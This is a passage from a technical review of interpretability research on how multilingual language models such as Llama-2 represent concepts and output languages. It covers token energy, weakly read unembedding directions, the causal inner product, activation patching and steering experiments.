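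The final layer's state is used only to predict tokens, through multiplication by U, yet its token energy reaches only about 30% in translation into Chinese. If a score of 20% means that a state is "largely orthogonal" to the tokens, a score of 30% means much the same, so the description also applies to the final layer's states. Measured by mean squared cosine, the middle layers are at 4/9 of the final level, a difference that hardly suggests a different kind of space.

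The final score may be so low partly because softmax doesn't require a high cosine. Once the right token has a cosine of 0.1 or 0.15 and its competitors don't, the prediction is nearly certain, and removing whatever else the state contains would improve it little. The last layers may discard some of this other content, as Wendler and colleagues suggest, but with a score of 30%, much of it could remain.

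### A change in energy with no change in probability

A state can also gain energy without becoming more informative about the next word. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the energy, which depends on the cosines themselves rather than the differences between them.

The average of all logits equals the dot product of the hidden state with the average token vector, as Stollenwerk and colleagues note. If a state moves towards that average vector, all its logits tend to rise together. In the scenario where a dominant direction holds 5% of the total, if every token has the same component along that direction, a state with no component along it has a token energy of 21%. If the state's cosine with the direction then rises to 0.1, every logit rises by about 3.1, the probabilities barely change, and the energy rises to 48%. The added component makes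 up 1% of the state's squared length, the same share that raised the probability of "flower" to 97% and added two points of energy, but here it adds 27 points without favouring any word.

Energy squares the cosines, so the direction of the shift makes no difference. A state that lowers every logit by 3.1 also scores 48%. A state whose lens readout is pure noise can therefore have a higher energy than the 70B model reaches even when it is about to output an English word.

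In the third phase, the energy rises from 20% to 30% as the output switches to Chinese. In the same scenario, a cosine of only 0.05 with the shared direction would produce the entire rise and add about 1.6 to every logit. Nobody has shown that this happens in Llama-2, but Stollenwerk and colleagues describe the final hidden state aligning with the average token vector in models of 16 to 221 million parameters, in training setups where the logits tend to grow out of control. The rise could therefore reflect a move towards Chinese words, a shift along the shared direction, or both.

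### Centering, learned weights and outlier coordinates

Subtracting the average token vector from every row of U fixes this problem. Stollenwerk and colleagues do this after every training step to keep the logits small, and show that the subtraction changes neither the probabilities nor the logits' standard deviation. *Kronecker Embeddings* likewise centers token embeddings before computing any cosines.

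Centering could change token energy a lot. In the 5% scenario, it removes the dominant direction and raises the score of a random direction from 21% to 85%, although the model's predictions stay the same. The subtraction has to come before the rows are rescaled to length 1, because only a uniform shift in the actual logits leaves the softmax output unchanged. It is hard to know how much of the "20%" describes the hidden states until someone centers U and repeats the measurement.

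The learned weights in the final normalization, often called the gain, create another ambiguity. Llama-2 applies the gain to the state. Cancedda instead multiplies the columns of U by it, which gives the same logits but different cosines.

How closely a state points towards a token depends on whether the gain is applied to the state or absorbed into U, even though both calculations describe the same model. For a state (9, 1), a gain of (0.1, 1) and a token vector (0, 1), applying the gain to the state gives (0.9, 1), whose cosine with the token is 0.74. Absorbing the gain into U leaves the state at (9, 1) and the token at (0, 1), and the cosine is 0.11. The logit is 1 in both cases. The short form of the energy formula assumes that every state has a squared length of exactly d, which is true before the gain is applied but generally not after.

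The example also shows why outlier coordinates matter. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the hidden state take far larger values than the rest. Suppose they make up 90% of a state's squared length and lie where U reads almost nothing. If the remainder would score 60% by itself, the whole state scores 19%. The word is still encoded in the same direction, but the outlier coordinates lower the score. Cancedda found an extreme case in Llama-2, where the state for the first token of the text has a very long component that U reads only weakly. Token energy was measured at the last token, so that case doesn't explain the 20%, but a milder version could.

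Dilution can also vary by layer. Hidden states, before normalization, often get longer from layer to layer, so a word component that stays the same length makes up a shrinking share of the total.

### The case for the metric

The best defense of token energy is that Wendler and colleagues mainly use it to compare layers of the same model. The missing denominator depends only on U, so it is the same at every layer and cancels out of any ratio between layers. Whatever the chance level is, the mean squared cosine in the 70B model more than doubles over the last ten layers, after changing little over the previous 70. This abrupt change comes where the lens switches from English to Chinese, which suggests that the last layers do something different from the earlier ones, even if a shared shift turns out to explain part of the change.

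That defense doesn't apply to comparisons between models. The 7B and 13B models have different denominators, so the difference between their energies may reflect the geometry of their token vectors more than how either model represents concepts.

Token energy also puts a rough upper limit on the English word's share of a middle-layer state. If a typical token scores 100%, a state with a cosine of 0.2 with that token scores at least 20% from the word alone, unless the rest of the state cancels it. So the word probably takes up no more than about 4% of the state's squared length, but about 1% is enough for the lens to decode it with confidence.

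That limit leaves open whether the concept lies along the token vectors or along directions that contribute little to U's output. Centering the metric, applying the gain consistently and adding a random baseline would be easy and would make the metric much easier to interpret, but it would still be an average over the whole state. Telling the two cases apart requires splitting the state by direction and finding out what each part does.

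## Directions that the unembedding barely reads: what they carry and whether concepts lie there

Token energy reduces a hidden state to one number, so very different states can get the same score. In the three-band approximation of Llama-2 70B's token vectors, a state that lies entirely in the middle band scores the same as one with 38% of its squared length in the strongest band and 62% in the weakest. Their profiles differ, however. A state's profile lists the share of its squared length in each of 20 bands, formed by dividing the ordered list of U's right singular vectors into equal parts. For a random direction, every share is about 5%.

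Researchers can also disrupt one band at a time and see which abilities get worse. If the middle layers keep concepts in directions that U barely reads, damaging the last bands should impair the model's ability to process meaning.

### The darkest 5% in Llama-2

Cancedda found that the direction corresponding to Llama-2's one large singular value closely tracks how common each token is in text, so some of a state's token energy may reflect a general leaning towards common or rare tokens. The other singular values are roughly level and drop only at the very end. Cancedda called the subspace of the last 5% of singular vectors "dark", after dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. It has about 205 dimensions in the 7B model and 410 in the 70B model.

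The study began with the guess that a model might use the dark space for global features of a text, which matter over long stretches but shouldn't disturb the prediction of the next word. This is close to the idea of a concept space. Some parts of the model have output weights that point mostly into the dark space, so they could write such features there.

Cancedda tested this by deleting components of the hidden states and measuring the average loss over 405 English prompts. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the 13B model, deleting the components that are dark for both U and the input vectors raised the loss more than deleting random directions, up to about layer 20 or 25 of 40.

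The cause was attention sinks. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier positions, and each head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over those positions, even when none of them holds anything useful. Models learn to put the surplus weight on the first token, a beginning-of-text marker that is the same in every prompt. Whatever a head copies from there should affect the next word as little as possible, and a dark vector has very little effect. In the 13B model, layer 3 adds a very long and almost completely dark vector to the first token's state, where it stays until the last few layers erase it.

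To check this explanation, Cancedda swapped the weakly read components between different texts, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting them. The first token, which is the sink, has the same state in all texts, so the swap changed every position except that one. After the swap, the last 5% of directions no longer mattered more than their neighbors. When Cancedda deleted components only at the first token, the last 5% again mattered more.

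A further filter kept the dark space but deleted the five bands just above it, which make up 25% of all directions. Applied after layer 12 of the 13B model, it raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 8.5% to 6.5%. If most of the useful content at layer 12 were in weakly read directions, the loss would probably have risen more. However, the prompts were in English, and Cancedda warns that languages in other scripts might behave differently.

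Tokens that attract a lot of attention from later positions have unusually large dark components, but their states don't resemble the first token's. Cancedda could not tell whether these tokens are additional sinks or do something else.

### The dark space after the first token

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) intervened on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models have 4,096-dimensional hidden states and a 205-dimensional dark space. All the interventions left the first token untouched, so damage to its attention sink can't explain the results.

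Their simplest test measures copying. The model reads a sequence of 64 random tokens twice in a row and normally predicts the second copy almost perfectly. The researchers replaced the dark component of each state in four consecutive layers with the one from the same position in another random sequence, then restored the state's original length. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero for most four-layer windows in the first two thirds of the model. It fell less in Llama-3.1-8B.

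To check whether the swap had simply broken the model, the researchers looked for a comparison block of directions from the middle of U's ranking whose disruption raises the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount, to within 0.01. Swapping those directions left Qwen3-8B's copying largely intact.

The researchers then tested the model on questions about a passage. In the NQ-Swap dataset, the passage contains a false answer and the model is supposed to follow it. One passage says that Gyanendra of Nepal played Crocodile Dundee, when in fact Paul Hogan did. The score is the share of questions for which the model gives the passage's answer a higher probability than the remembered one. ConflictQA works the same way. Other questions have no passage and test memory alone, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. Because natural texts differ in length, the researchers shuffled the dark components among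 the positions of a single text instead of exchanging them between texts, and matched the control again for this procedure.

| Model | Test | No change | Dark space shuffled | Middle directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities, from memory | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
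| Llama-3.1-8B | ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cities, from memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores are for shuffling in layers 20–23. Shuffling the dark space lowered scores on sports and celebrity questions answered from memory by at most 0.02. Doing as much general damage required shuffling 2,648 middle directions in Qwen3-8B and 1,046 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the dark directions are individually far more important than typical ones. In Qwen3-8B, the NQ-Swap score fell steadily as more dark directions were shuffled, from 0.76 with the last 32 to 0.63 with 64 and 0.37 with 128. Amplifying the dark component made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama-3.1-8B this worked only up to a modest strength.

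The two studies are compatible, although Cancedda's swap suggested that the dark space does little after the first token. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that dark swaps hardly change the loss on ordinary text in most layers. Average loss seems to be a poor test of whether a model can look things up in its context, particularly on Cancedda's prompts, which averaged only 33 tokens.

However, being able to use context is different from having a concept space. To answer from a passage, a model has to find the right position and copy from it. The dark space could carry signals that guide this search without representing what any of the words mean. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the model uses dark directions to adjust its attention heads, but they have not established the mechanism. They also found that disrupting the dark space made the remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible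 name more probable by almost the same amount. The model seemed to lose access to the passage and favor any plausible answer instead.

The results on memory questions are weak evidence against concepts being stored in the darkest 5%. Shuffling gives the state for "Tokyo" the dark component of some other word, yet the model still names the correct country. Qwen3-8B may have already retrieved the answer by layer 20 of its 36 layers, but shuffling in layers 16–19 also did little harm. Scores on the three sets of memory questions were between 0.92 and 0.99.

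The experiments support the claim, in Wendler and colleagues' account of Llama-2, that a middle-layer state carries context in directions that have little effect on the logits. In the "fleur" prompt, some of the information that the answer should be Chinese may well lie in such directions, but the experiments don't test this because they used English questions.

Llama-2 may use its dark space similarly. In the 7B chat model, the share of a state's length that lies in the dark space helps to separate answers that are faithful to a source document from answers that aren't, with an AUROC of 0.72 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Middle directions score 0.50 and random ones 0.52.

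### Extra length that lowers confidence

Even in the final layer, the dark component makes up 58% of the state's length in Llama-3.1-8B and 77% in Qwen3-8B, according to Kuleshova and colleagues. That is 34% and 59% of the squared length, and the component is concentrated in 5% of the directions. It accounts for only 25% of the logit vector's length in Llama-3.1-8B and 11% in Qwen3-8B. If it added nothing to the token energy, it would lower the final state's score by about a fifth in Llama-3.1-8B and by more than a third in Qwen3-8B.

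Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that one use for this length is to control confidence. Each neuron adds a variable amount of one fixed vector, its output vector, to the hidden state. Some neurons in the last layer have large output vectors that barely change the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so it should have shrunk these vectors if they were useless.

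Directions that the unembedding barely reads can still affect the output through the final normalization. In the toy model, the state (5, 2, 14) gives "flower" a probability of 97%. If a neuron doubles the third coordinate, which U maps to zero, the state becomes almost twice as long, so normalization almost halves the other two coordinates. The logits change from 5.8, 2.3 and −5.8 to 3.0, 1.2 and −3.0, and the probability of "flower" falls to 86%, but the ranking of the words stays the same.

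To test this in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activity and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's divisor frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six of the "entropy neurons", freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop almost to zero for about the last 12 of its 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. The last layer of Llama-2 7B has a similar group of neurons.

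Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the same directions by applying sparse autoencoders to the hidden states. These networks learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary, and researchers often treat the dictionary's entries as the features a model represents. Near the output of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, only 0.4% of the entries lie to any notable degree in U's last ten singular directions.

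Three quarters of those entries are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, whereas a feature for flowers would presumably be active much less often. Sun and colleagues found the entries hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. One pair regulates entropy through the normalization, while others have no known function. So the last ten directions in this model don't seem to store word meanings, though ten is far fewer than 5% of the total.

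### Small singular values and close decisions

Dark directions can still affect which word the model chooses. A singular value measures how much a direction changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, but a prediction usually depends on only a few tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" 50% each. Raising one of these logits slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction. The same change to two tokens with almost no probability moves the logit vector equally far but has almost no effect on the prediction.

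*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) uses this example to explain why a direction that separates only a few likely words can have a small singular value. Xu tested the idea on ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the final state's component in the darkest 5% of directions with its average over other documents, and compared this with changes of the same length in random subspaces. Changes in the dark directions moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. Relative to how far the logits moved, most bands of directions had effects within about a factor of two of those of random changes, and only the last few bands had much larger effects.

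The effect varies a lot between documents. In some models, the dark change altered the prediction more than a random one in barely half of the documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the additional loss. The dark directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates, and the loss rises with that share.

Xu's documents were English web text and computer code. If something similar holds for translation, the difference between "flower" and 花 could lie partly in directions with very small singular values. A state could then have most of its length in the dark space because it encodes a choice between two words, which is almost the opposite of a language-independent concept. A profile shows how strongly U reads a state's content across the whole vocabulary, but not whether that content is about words.

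### The causal inner product

Any ranking of directions by strength also depends on the coordinates used to measure length. Choosing where to apply the final normalization's learned weights is only one way to change these coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every token vector by any invertible matrix A and every final hidden state by the inverse transpose of A leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

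In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a principle for choosing the coordinates. Some concepts can vary independently of each other. A noun can be male or female and also English or French, in any combination. The researchers wanted the directions of such concepts to be at right angles, and they arrived at what they call the causal inner product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here u and v are differences between token vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and Σ is the covariance matrix of all token vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which token vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little.

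For example, suppose two-dimensional token vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Let the contrast between male and female words be (2, 1) and that between English and French words be (2, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.6, so they look related, but their causal inner product is 2 × 2 / 4 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0, so they are at right angles under that measure.

In the coordinates for this product, the token vectors vary equally in all directions, and every state would have a token energy of roughly 100%.

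The example also shows that a concept can have different profiles among token vectors and among hidden states. If gender is a single direction in the shared coordinates, then its direction among hidden states is Σ⁻¹ times its direction among token vectors. The contrast (2, 1) among token vectors becomes (0.5, 1) among hidden states, and the share of its squared length on the strong axis falls from 80% to 20%.

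The difference has a practical reason. If a hidden state moves by (0.5, 1), the logit difference between female and male words changes by 2, and the difference between English and French words doesn't change. If it moves by (2, 1), the first difference changes by 5 and the second by 3. To change the gender of the next word without changing its language, a model should therefore move the state mostly along the weak axis. A concept defined entirely by the output vocabulary can lie largely in directions that U reads weakly, so finding concepts there would not be enough to show that they are independent of words.

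It is less clear how well the theory describes real models. Park, Choe and Veitch found that concepts such as gender and translation are nearly orthogonal under their inner product in Llama-2 7B. But the survey by Lee and colleagues cites later work showing that even random concepts are often nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions, so the finding is weaker evidence for the theory than it seemed.

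### Carrying concepts between languages

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) originally wanted to use the causal inner product to move concepts from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best maps one language's hidden states onto another's, then applies that rotation to a concept's direction. Their version first rescales each language's states according to the covariance of that language's token vectors. If U's geometry reflects how meaning is organized, this rescaling should make the languages easier to align.

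The comparison covered 17 models and four language pairs, for a total of 68 cases. The rescaled version beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of them. A control that assigned the real variances to random directions beat the plain rotation in 51.0%. Both the rescaled version and the control improved cosine by about 0.001 on average. Chance alone would produce a difference between them at least this large 95% of the time (p = 0.95).

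The specific directions that U weights most heavily don't seem to help match concepts across languages. This is some evidence against the view that multilingual concepts are organized by U's strongest and weakest directions. It doesn't show whether languages share a concept space, because two languages could share one whose layout has nothing to do with U.

### Where 27 concepts lie

The failed test led Acharya and colleagues to look at where concept directions fall in U's ranking. They used 27 concepts, including gender, countries and their capitals, verb tenses, and translation pairs such as English and French. For each concept, they ran pairs of words through the model, each word in isolation, and averaged the differences between the two words' final-layer hidden states.

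They then ranked directions by how much the token vectors vary along them, from most to least, and measured how far down the ranking one must go to cover half of a concept's squared length. On average across the 17 models, the directions up to that point hold 93% of the vocabulary's variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. Half of a typical concept's squared length therefore lies in the directions that hold the last 7% of the variance.

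In the four models tested, however, contrasts taken directly from the token vectors, such as the average difference between the vectors for female and male words, lie further towards the strongly read directions than differences between random pairs of tokens do. Acharya and colleagues call this pattern a "dual geometry" and suggest that a transformer rotates meaning into weakly read directions as it processes a text.

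The causal inner product offers a simpler explanation. It predicts that a concept will lean towards strong directions among token vectors and weak ones among hidden states, with no rotation from layer to layer. Contrasts between token vectors and contrasts between hidden states also describe different things, so it isn't surprising that they give different directions. After a model reads "queen", its final state is used to predict what comes next, while the token vector for "queen" is used to predict "queen" itself.

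The pattern also varies across models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the halfway point is 77.1% for both concepts and random directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, concepts lie slightly further towards the strong directions than random directions do. The difference is clear in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where the halfway point is 62.0% for concepts and 73.6% for random directions. The Llama models, which are the closest relatives of Llama-2 in the sample, show essentially no effect on this metric.

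Acharya and colleagues put more weight on a second metric, which is negative for concepts in all 17 models. But a score of zero corresponds to a direction spread out like the vocabulary's variance, and random directions also score below zero. In the Qwen models, for which the paper lists both values, random directions score between −0.16 and −0.21 and concepts between −0.22 and −0.40. Concepts score lower than random directions in all of these models, though by only 0.05 in the smallest Qwen3 model.

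Part of the effect could come from subtracting one state from another, which cancels whatever the two words share, and much of that may lie in strong directions. The researchers therefore also tried two methods without subtraction, taking directions from sparse autoencoders and training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a hidden state. In plots for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of these concept directions still lean further towards the weak end than random ones. But the margin can be small. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions average −0.185, while random directions average −0.175.

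Acharya and colleagues think that concepts lie away from the strong directions because grammar occupies them. If so, pushing a state along the strong part of a concept direction should disrupt the text more than pushing it along the weak part. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a push size the researchers chose after seeing results for several sizes, the strong part raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 383% and the weak part by 223%. Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern at some push sizes, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not.

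A part-of-speech classifier did better with the strongest tenth of the directions than with the weakest tenth in six of eight models, though the advantage was at most about five percentage points. On Chinese text, it did better with the weakest tenth in both Qwen models tested. The division between grammar and meaning is therefore modest, and it may depend on the language as well as the model.

### How far the results reach into the middle layers

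Most of these concept directions, including all the difference-of-means directions and the probes, come from the final layer. Only the sparse autoencoders use earlier layers, which are layers 20 and 31 in two Gemma models and layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured when the proposed rotation takes place. They also used only contrasts between single words and did not test Llama-2.

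The theory has the same limit. Park, Choe and Veitch start from the fact that the difference between two tokens' logits equals the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between their token vectors. This holds by construction only for the hidden state that the unembedding matrix U multiplies, so Lee and colleagues restrict the results of Park, Choe and Veitch and of Jiang and colleagues to the last layer.

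Experiments nevertheless tend to find the clearest linear representations of concepts in the middle of the network. One study that the survey cites found that, in a 28-layer model, probes and interventions for traits such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

In Llama-2 70B, the state at layer 50 passes through another 30 layers before it reaches U. Those layers can make a direction with a tiny singular value determine the next word, or erase a direction with a large one. So at layer 50, a singular value describes only what a direction would contribute to the output if the model stopped there.

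## Experiments that swap concept and language separately

Researchers can see what 30 further layers do with a hidden state by putting it into another run and letting those layers finish. A singular value of U can't predict this. Dumas and colleagues used this method, called activation patching, in Llama-2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. They paired translation prompts, like the one with "fleur", that shared only their layout. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon".

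The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt and pasted it into the lemon prompt at the same layer. They repeated this for every layer with 200 pairs of prompts, and counted every synonym that a multilingual dictionary lists for each concept. The layer of the patch determined the answer:

| Patched layer | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
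| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) |

From layer 12, the pasted state encodes Italian as the output language but doesn't yet encode the concept, so the model still takes "lemon" from the prompt it is reading. The state comes to encode the concept over layers 16 to 20, about where the logit lens starts to decode English words.

Before layer 12, the state at the last token seems to hold nothing about the translation. Dumas and colleagues tested this by replacing that state with states from prompts that listed random words in random languages and so contained no solvable task. Doing this in layers 0–11 did not harm the translation, so the last token, a quotation mark, probably just marks where the answer goes.

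The order in which a model computes language and concept may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study by Fierro and colleagues, who found that models compute the concept before the language when recalling facts. The stage with "limone" is less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models compute language and concept in overlapping layers.

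### One concept averaged over five languages

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. If concept and language are disentangled, a state is roughly the sum of a vector for the concept and a vector for the language. The model then needs only one procedure per output language to turn a concept into a word. If they are entangled, the states for German "Buch" and French "livre" share no part that the model can use by itself, and it needs a procedure for every ordered pair of languages, which for ten languages is 90 procedures instead of 10.

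To decide between them, the researchers intervened at the word to be translated instead of the last token. They replaced the states at the French word for "lemon" with those at the German word for "book", in a chosen layer and all later ones. When the replacement started anywhere in layers 0–15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Both explanations allow this result, but they disagree about what happens when the pasted state is an average over several languages. If the states are disentangled, the average keeps the concept and blurs only the language:

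average state = z(book) + [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)] / 5

Given the average, the model assigned the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than it did with a single source language. If concept and language were entangled, it should have been unable to translate the average. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement seems to come from the variety of languages. It also appeared in the five other models tested this way, including Llama-2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

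Chinese was both one of the five source languages and the language the target prompt asked for, so some of the improvement could come from copying the Chinese word. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Dumas and colleagues gave the model a list of words with their definitions and replaced the states at the last word with an average from Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean definition prompts. The model then wrote a definition in English or Chinese. According to a sentence-similarity model, these definitions matched the dictionary about as well as, or better than, the ones the model wrote when it saw the word itself.

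The argument also assumes that entangled states would interfere with one another. If each translation procedure instead responded in proportion to its own input, averaging would give each of five procedures a fifth of its usual signal. All five would promote the same Chinese word, so their total effect would be as strong as before. The disentangled explanation is still more plausible, because real layers aren't that linear and it needs far fewer procedures, but the test supports it less decisively than the word "muddle" suggests.

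The experiments used simple nouns that are easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't study words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Attention heads that carry the concept

The averaging test concerns the states at the source word, whereas the logit lens decodes "flower" at the last token. Research on attention heads that copy information between positions helps connect the two. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens.

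The researchers gave the model random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing" (tokens "w", "ax" and "wing"), then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". In a second version, they changed the first half so that "waxwing" no longer appeared. They then restored one attention head's output, at the position just before the final "w", to its value from the first version. The next token at that position is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more probable must carry information about more than the next token. The researchers call such heads concept induction heads. Token induction heads copy random tokens one at a time.

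In Llama-2 7B, the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads, out of 1,024 heads, were patched at the last token from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. If the first prompt translated "child", the model now produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch transferred the concept but not the output language. Patching function vector heads, which promote the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, changed the language instead. When their outputs came from a French–English prompt, the model answered a German–Russian prompt with that prompt's own concept, but in English.

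Concept and language can therefore also change separately at the last token. Deleting attention heads similarly separates meaning from spelling. Llama-2 7B gets worse at translation and synonyms without its concept heads, but it can still copy nonsense. If the 32 strongest token heads are deleted instead, it tends to paraphrase a sentence it should copy.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned the same heads into filters for hidden states. Each head reads a hidden state through one matrix, V, and writes the result through another, O. The product OV describes what the head would extract from any state and add to the running sum. Adding up the products for the 80 concept heads gives a single matrix:

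L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying a hidden state by L keeps mainly what these heads would copy. The researchers tested this filter with analogies, such as whether Athens − Greece + China lands closest to Beijing. For capital cities, the filtered states gave the right answer about 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw states. A filter made from the token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding".

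The matrix L has full rank, so it doesn't strictly define a subspace. But the analogies work just as well with only its 256 largest singular values, or 6% of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Most of a hidden state apparently has little to do with the word's meaning in this sense, and this unrelated part interferes with the arithmetic. This fits the suspicion that unrelated content lowers the token energy of middle-layer states.

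Despite its name, the "token subspace" need not match the directions that U reads strongly. It holds what certain heads copy about how a word is written, and Feucht and colleagues identified both subspaces from attention weights, without using U. The 256 directions of the concept filter could lie largely in U's dark space, which has 205 dimensions in this model, or almost entirely outside it. Comparing the directions that L writes to with U's singular vectors would take little compute and bear directly on the dispute.

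### Steering through English

Even if languages share a representation of a concept, that representation might still suit English best. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model maps text in different languages, as well as code, images and sound, into one shared space, which the logit lens can partly interpret through the language that dominates the training data. Even when Llama-3 reads ordinary Chinese text, the lens gives the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself from layer 17 until layer 31. Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, shows the reverse when it reads English.

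To see whether the shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model writes. Their vector was the difference between the middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad", or for the corresponding words in Spanish or Chinese. They then scored the sentiment of Llama-3's continuations of 1,000 texts in each language:

| Text | No steering | Negative, own language | Negative, English | Positive, own language | Positive, English |
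|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues call the cross-lingual steering consistently successful, which seems too strong. The English vectors changed the score by at most 0.017, while the standard deviations across ten random seeds were between 0.022 and 0.040. The positive Chinese vector even made Chinese texts more negative. The results are compatible with a shared space but provide little evidence about whether English has a special status in it.

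Their other interventions are more informative because they used rows of U. In Python, range(5) and range(0, 5) mean the same thing, and programmers call the two arguments "start" and "end". Wu and colleagues subtracted the token vector for "end" from the one for "start" and added a multiple of the difference to Llama-2's layer-17 hidden state at the opening parenthesis. When the multiple was large enough, up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls turned into calls that begin with 0.

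The model's answer is "0", so the push did more than raise the logit of "start". Later layers must have used the token vector as information about what the argument should do. In a similar test with SALMONN, a model that processes sound, adding the difference between two animals' token vectors shifted the model's answer about whether the animal in a recording was a mammal.

These results are some of the best evidence for unembedding alignment in the middle layers. If concepts there were orthogonal to the token vectors, or lay along heavily rotated versions of them, adding a row of U should have no effect or the wrong one. But a strong enough intervention can work even if the overlap is small. The results show that the later layers can use a token vector, not that most of the concept in the model's own states lies along it.

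Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make a stronger case for English. They had four large models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Chinese, and steered them towards 72 target words. They built each steering vector from sentences in a single language, and counted steering as successful if the model used the target word and stayed coherent. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than those from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well if the space were neutral.

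That conclusion also assumes that the vectors are equally good estimates of the concept. A model trained on far more English will probably represent an English sentence more accurately, so the English vector may contain less noise. Averaging over languages helped in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that such noise is considerable. English vectors could therefore have an advantage even in a neutral concept space, though Schut and colleagues did find that vectors for the same topic contain a part specific to their language.

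The logit lens showed that the models mostly route nouns and verbs through English. For Chinese output, the share of all words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. In another experiment, blending the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and another language generally kept the models' accuracy between their accuracies for the two languages. The language of the answer shifted, with a tendency towards English. This would be expected if the fact and the language were separate parts of the hidden state.

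### English as the default output language

The tendency towards English suggests another explanation for the logit lens results. Suppose a word's logit is the sum of a concept part and a language part. In the middle layers, the concept part might add 6 to the logits of both "flower" and 花, while a default setting adds 5 to the logits of all English words. "Flower" then has a logit of 11 and 花 has 6, so the lens makes "flower" about 148 times as probable. If the last layers move the bonus of 5 from English words to Chinese words, 花 becomes about 148 times as probable as "flower". The lens output then changes from English to Chinese even though the concept itself was never represented in English.

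In Wendler and colleagues' sketch, by contrast, the same readout arises because the concept direction itself leans towards English.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide the most detailed evidence for a default. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. They also tried patching in the state for a different sentence, an average over all good runs, and the average difference between good and bad runs. Only the state for the same sentence contains that sentence's own content. They patched only the first generated token, so any lasting change had to follow from that one intervention.

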